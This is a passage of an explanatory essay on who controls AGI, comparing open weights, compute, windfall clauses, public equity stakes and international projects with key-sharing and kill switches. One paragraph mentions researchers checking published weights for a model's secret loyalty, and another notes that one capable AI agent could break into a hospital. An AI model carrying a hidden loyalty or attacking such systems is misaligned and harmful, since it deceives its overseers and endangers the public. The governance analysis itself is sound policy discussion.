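The danger of a release also depends on what people can already download. A new open model adds the most risk when it is the first to provide a harmful ability, and much less when it only matches existing ones. Konwinski takes the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and says he does not want "openness at all costs".

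A developer could compromise by being open now and closing later, when its models become dangerous. But Bostrom noticed that if the developer can change its mind, nobody can rely on its promise to share AGI. Releasing a model credibly limits the owner's power because the release cannot be undone, but this also makes it dangerous.

### How much power comes with a copy?

An AGI model stored in a file does nothing until somebody runs it. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent AI workers, depending on how much computing each one needs. The table applies the same assumptions to two smaller holders of the model, using today's computers.

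| Holder | Calculations a second | Workers, if AI needs a lot of computing | Workers, if AI needs little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with one eight-chip server | About 10¹⁶ | One, at a tenth of human speed | 1,000 |
| The chips available on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer | About 10¹⁹ | 100 | 1 million |
| The largest AI company in 2030 | About 10²³ | 1 million | 10 billion |

Smaller holders will have better machines by 2030, which may narrow the gap, but it would still be enormous even if their computers became 100 times faster. The owner of the single server would have the same model as the company but roughly a ten-millionth of its workforce.

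For some purposes, being able to run more copies of a model than anyone else hardly matters. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord needs one good AI lawyer, and a thousand more would add little. A small firm could get most of what it wanted from a few copies. In military research or drug design, where many teams can try different ideas at once, the company's extra copies would be a huge advantage. The company could also get better answers, because a model often does better when it can use more computing on a problem. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules against misuse even where many people have the model, if only a few control the computing needed to get the best from it.

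Ordinary holders could matter more together. A million eight-chip servers could do about 10²² calculations a second, a tenth of the company's total. But their owners would be working on different projects, while the company could put all its copies to work on one plan. Holders could also rent more chips if cloud companies had some to spare and were willing to rent to them.

Bostrom predicted that sharing software would make hardware the main source of power. Influence over AGI would then depend more on existing wealth and political power, and less on which laboratory made the crucial discovery. Someone who trusts governments and established institutions more than a lucky start-up might welcome this, but it would do little for a poor country with no data centres. If the world already had plenty of chips and lacked only one final idea, however, openness could let a very small group find it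 and get ahead of everyone else.

Running AI models takes computing hardware, which weakens the case for open weights as a check on power more than the case against them. One capable agent might be enough to break into a hospital, but it would take a great many to counterbalance a company with a billion AI workers. An ordinary person with the weights might therefore be able to cause a disaster but have far too little power to restrain the owner of AGI. Independent researchers could still examine published weights for a secret loyalty without a giant data centre, but they would learn nothing about a different model that the company kept for itself.

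Publishing models still makes sense when society can withstand their misuse, because it gives people alternatives and reduces the owner's control over customers. For the most dangerous models, sharing with independent bodies looks safer, but those bodies would need computing power as well as the weights. A law reserving 1% of the largest company's computing for courts, legislators and auditors would give them about 10²¹ calculations a second, roughly 100 times the capacity of the Swiss machine and enough to run 10,000 to 100 million AI workers. These workers could not match everything the company did, but they could check much of it, as long as the reserved computers were somewhere the company could not switch them off.

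## Could ownership and decisions be shared?

Courts and auditors with their own computing power could watch the owner of AGI more closely, but the company would still collect the profits and make most of the decisions. Some proposals would share both. But a company can issue shares that earn profits and carry no votes, as Anthropic does for its business partners, so the public could profit from AGI without gaining any say in how its owner used it.

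*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as a separate meaning of "democratising", with aims such as easing the harm from lost jobs and rewarding the human work behind the training data. A company or a government could achieve both aims without giving anyone a vote on decisions about AI.

### A promise to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise, before they know whether they will succeed, to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. As with an income tax, the rate rises with each band of profit, and the bands are set as shares of the world's yearly economic output. The table applies this scheme to the paper's own example, a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, and to a more extreme invented one.

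| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed on $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion | Owed on $20 trillion when world output is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $5 trillion |
| Total | | $488 billion, about 10% of the profit | $6.8 trillion, about 34% of the profit |

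In the invented example the company gives away an enormous sum, keeps about $13 trillion a year and makes every decision it made before.

No AI developer is close to having to pay. If world output is about $120 trillion, a company owes nothing until its yearly profit passes $120 billion. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they approved it. But the promise may be expensive now. If the chance of such a profit is 20%, the expected cost is 20 times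 as high, or about $13 billion.

Elected governments could instead tax the windfall and decide how to spend it, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. They argue that a clause needs only one company's consent, while a tax needs a political majority, and that its money can go to people in other countries. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. Even an honest company could spend nearly all its income on research, report little profit and become more powerful every year.

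### Small public stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The government would manage the fund, AI companies would help pay for it, and every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", would get a stake in the growth AI brings (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*).

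The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had offered the American government 5% of its equity for no cash, through a new public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman also floated the idea of all the leading AI companies doing the same. The talks were at an early stage.

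$42.6 billion divided among about 340 million Americans is about $125 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. The stake would have to grow enormously before its payouts could replace anyone's wages.

A 5% stake would also give the government little power, because even if its shares had ordinary voting rights, the holders of the other 95% could outvote it. Trump has pointed to his government's deal with Intel as a model. In that deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and got no seat on the board. When TIME asked whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

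*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflict. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it orders that company to stop. The conflict is mild with a 5% stake, since a pause that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the fund about $4 billion.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement in October. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the company planned to put 5% of its shares in a fund that the company itself would own, if shareholders approved. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board could add another 2%. If these rises compound, tenfold growth would allow five additions, for a total of 15%.

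When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but found it hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic has ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political giving. But charities and researchers who hope for a grant would have a reason not to criticise the company, so such a gift could add to the company's influence instead of sharing it. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, which would avoid that problem. He promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America but did not explain how he would do this.

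### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' equity, collected in shares. It would cover any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days.

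*An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains how this would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the government, so the existing owners would keep their shares but together own only half the company. The rule would apply to every class of shares, so if a founder held special shares with extra votes, the public fund would receive an equal number of them.

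A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint representatives to each company's board. The president would choose the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety. The board representatives would have to pursue aims such as public safety and workers' welfare even when this hurt the company, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

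Half the votes would be enough to block any shareholder decision that needs a majority, but one vote short of passing one. Most decisions about training or using a model never reach shareholders, so the board seats might matter more. The bill's supporters could reasonably say that it is the only profit-sharing plan discussed here that also restrains the owner.

The payments might weaken that restraint. Sanders says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", but using that ability could reduce their payments. He expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% of its value each year, or a little over $1,000 per American. If the commission ordered a pause that lowered share prices by a tenth, each person's payment would fall by about $100.

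It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Anthropic was worth roughly $2 trillion when it listed. Paying 5% of half that value each year would take $50 billion, about three-quarters of the company's revenue. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but it would then lose votes. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies made no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

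The American Action Forum objects that public directors would serve political goals, and that a company with officials on its board could get favoured treatment for government contracts or seek rules that keep out new competitors. It also points out that one owner would hold half of every competing AI company. American law generally stops a person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive behaviour, but this ban would be hard to enforce when all the commission's representatives have the same instructions.

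Critics on the left object that a much smaller public stake would leave the owners in charge. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public equity but could not support 50%. Sanders considers the companies' interests fundamentally at odds with the public's, and complains that they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who favour regulation. Others on the left, such as Ackerman, want to nationalise the companies entirely. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even if it passed, it would not give people outside America any money or votes.

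### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave companies in control of AGI and let the whole world invest in them. In his most detailed example, one American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments, including those of American rivals. Any one country's share is capped at perhaps 20%. The company follows stricter board procedures than an ordinary large firm. The American government can still block unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes, a promise that a tax like Sanders's would break.

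Bostrom calls this model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. Its main attraction is that it could be set up quickly, because company law and stock exchanges already exist. It also gives powerful people everywhere a financial reason to defend the company against seizure by its own government, but they would also have a reason to oppose safety rules that lowered the share price.

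The model can also separate profits from votes. As an illustration, Bostrom describes classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company has 900 shares of the first class, 99 of the second and a single share of the third. The total is

900 × 1 + 99 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 2,890 votes.

The holder of the single share gets 0.1% of the profits and 35% of the votes. The 900 ordinary shares together carry 90% of the profits and 31% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely, but nothing in the structure guarantees it. Anthropic's listing in November let many more people share its profits but left the founders and the trust in control.

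Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A national project would leave out almost 96% of humanity, but stakes would be extremely unequal under either model. Someone with no savings would get no vote in the company unless a government or charity bought shares on their behalf.

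The company would hold the weights, so foreign shareholders would depend on American promises. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving each country a digital key. The computers would run only while enough countries sent regular signed messages. Any two-thirds of the countries, for example, might be able to stop them together, but no single country could.

### A joint project between governments

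Governments could also build AGI together. CERN, the European physics laboratory, belongs to its member states, which each have one vote on its council. A "CERN for AGI" would be fairer to other countries than an American project. But Bostrom expects it to be slow to set up and expensive for governments, and a staff drawn from many countries would make secrets hard to keep. Secrecy would matter more than it does at CERN because AGI, unlike CERN's particle discoveries, could be used to attack a power grid.

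Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, gave member countries votes based on how much they invested in the system and used it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model in detail. It defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models, and members would need the project's approval to train large models of their own. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the threshold in California's safety law.

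| | Open global investment | "CERN for AGI" | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Shareholders, by the number and class of their shares | Member states, one vote each if it copied CERN | Countries, by their stake, with 52% for the United States |
| Who holds the weights? | The company | The joint organisation | The nine founders, each with an encrypted part |
| Who can stop a training run? | The company or its home government, and perhaps a group of other states with keys | The members' council | The members by vote, or founders with kill switches |
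| What if a member leaves? | It sells its shares | The treaty would have to settle this | The draft treaty has no rule for it |

The Intelsat plan's voting rules matter most, because they determine whether the other members could restrain the United States. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders together 15%, and countries that obey the rules 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whose values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

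There is a weakness in the arithmetic. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% of the votes,

which is more than two-thirds. Only the founders' separate agreement would then restrain it, and the draft treaty leaves that requirement out. A government that signed the draft as it stands might find that it had no veto at all.

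The technical safeguards would be harder to evade through argument. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so America could not do it alone. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computers would be on American soil. Every founder's leaders would therefore have access to kill switches. If a single founder could use them alone, and each had a 5% chance of doing so for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Requiring three founders to act together would cut the chance to less than 1%, but it would also make a justified shutdown slower.

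If the United States left the project, the other eight members could still decrypt the weights, since that takes only six members. But the United States would keep half the computers and probably the engineers who knew how to build the model again. If the Netherlands left, the project would lose little computing power but might lose access to the machines that make advanced chips. A treaty would need to settle in advance whether a departing member kept its key, its equity and the data centres on its territory.

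### Why would anyone join?

The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips from an Intelsat-style project. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

Smaller countries would get a share of the profits for staying out of the race. Half of their 10% would go to countries equally and half according to population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would receive

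5% ÷ 180 + 5% × 1% ≈ 0.08% of the profits.

If the project made a profit of $20 trillion, the country would receive about $16 billion a year, which would transform many national budgets. But the country would have little influence over the project. If the project later cut the payments, the country's best protection would be to threaten to build AGI itself, which it probably could not do by then.

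Open global investment is much easier to join because an investor only has to buy shares, but for the same reason it does less to prevent a race. China could own part of an American company and still build its own AGI, and Bostrom expects it might. Forethought's plan would reduce racing only if the countries able to compete joined or agreed to stop, and China would be invited as an ordinary member, not a founder.

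Forethought's earlier note on a single Western project argued that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. The later note tentatively favours an international project, mainly because several democracies would check one another. The author is not confident, and the main doubts include bureaucracy and concentrated power.

### Could a well-meant coalition still take power illegitimately?

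A coalition of democracies would be more legitimate than one company or one country, but it might still take power that nobody had given it. The nine founding members have about 9% of the world's population. If their project could disarm every other army or automate most of the economy, everyone else would depend on the members' goodwill. They might be better off, but they would no longer be free to refuse the coalition's decisions.

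According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI may reach a point where it determines what happens next for the whole world. The project could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

A project's good intentions may not last once it no longer needs other people's cooperation, because it would be under less pressure to behave decently and would attract people who want power for its own sake. This applies to governments as much as to companies, and also to an alliance if its members come to believe they share interests opposed to everyone else's.

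A defender of the project can argue that somebody may build AGI anyway, and that a coalition with voting rules is better than whoever would otherwise build it first. If only bad options remain, the coalition may well be the least bad. But this argument justifies the project only while the alternatives are worse, and the people running the project would judge whether they are.

The coalition would be more legitimate if parliaments voted on the treaty after a public debate and countries outside it could negotiate binding rights instead of accepting payments. Both take time, and a government that expects AGI within a year or two may feel it can't wait. Forethought's draft therefore makes the first treaty temporary and requires members to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if AGI arrived before they agreed, the founders would already control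 it during the negotiations, and other countries would have little to bargain with.
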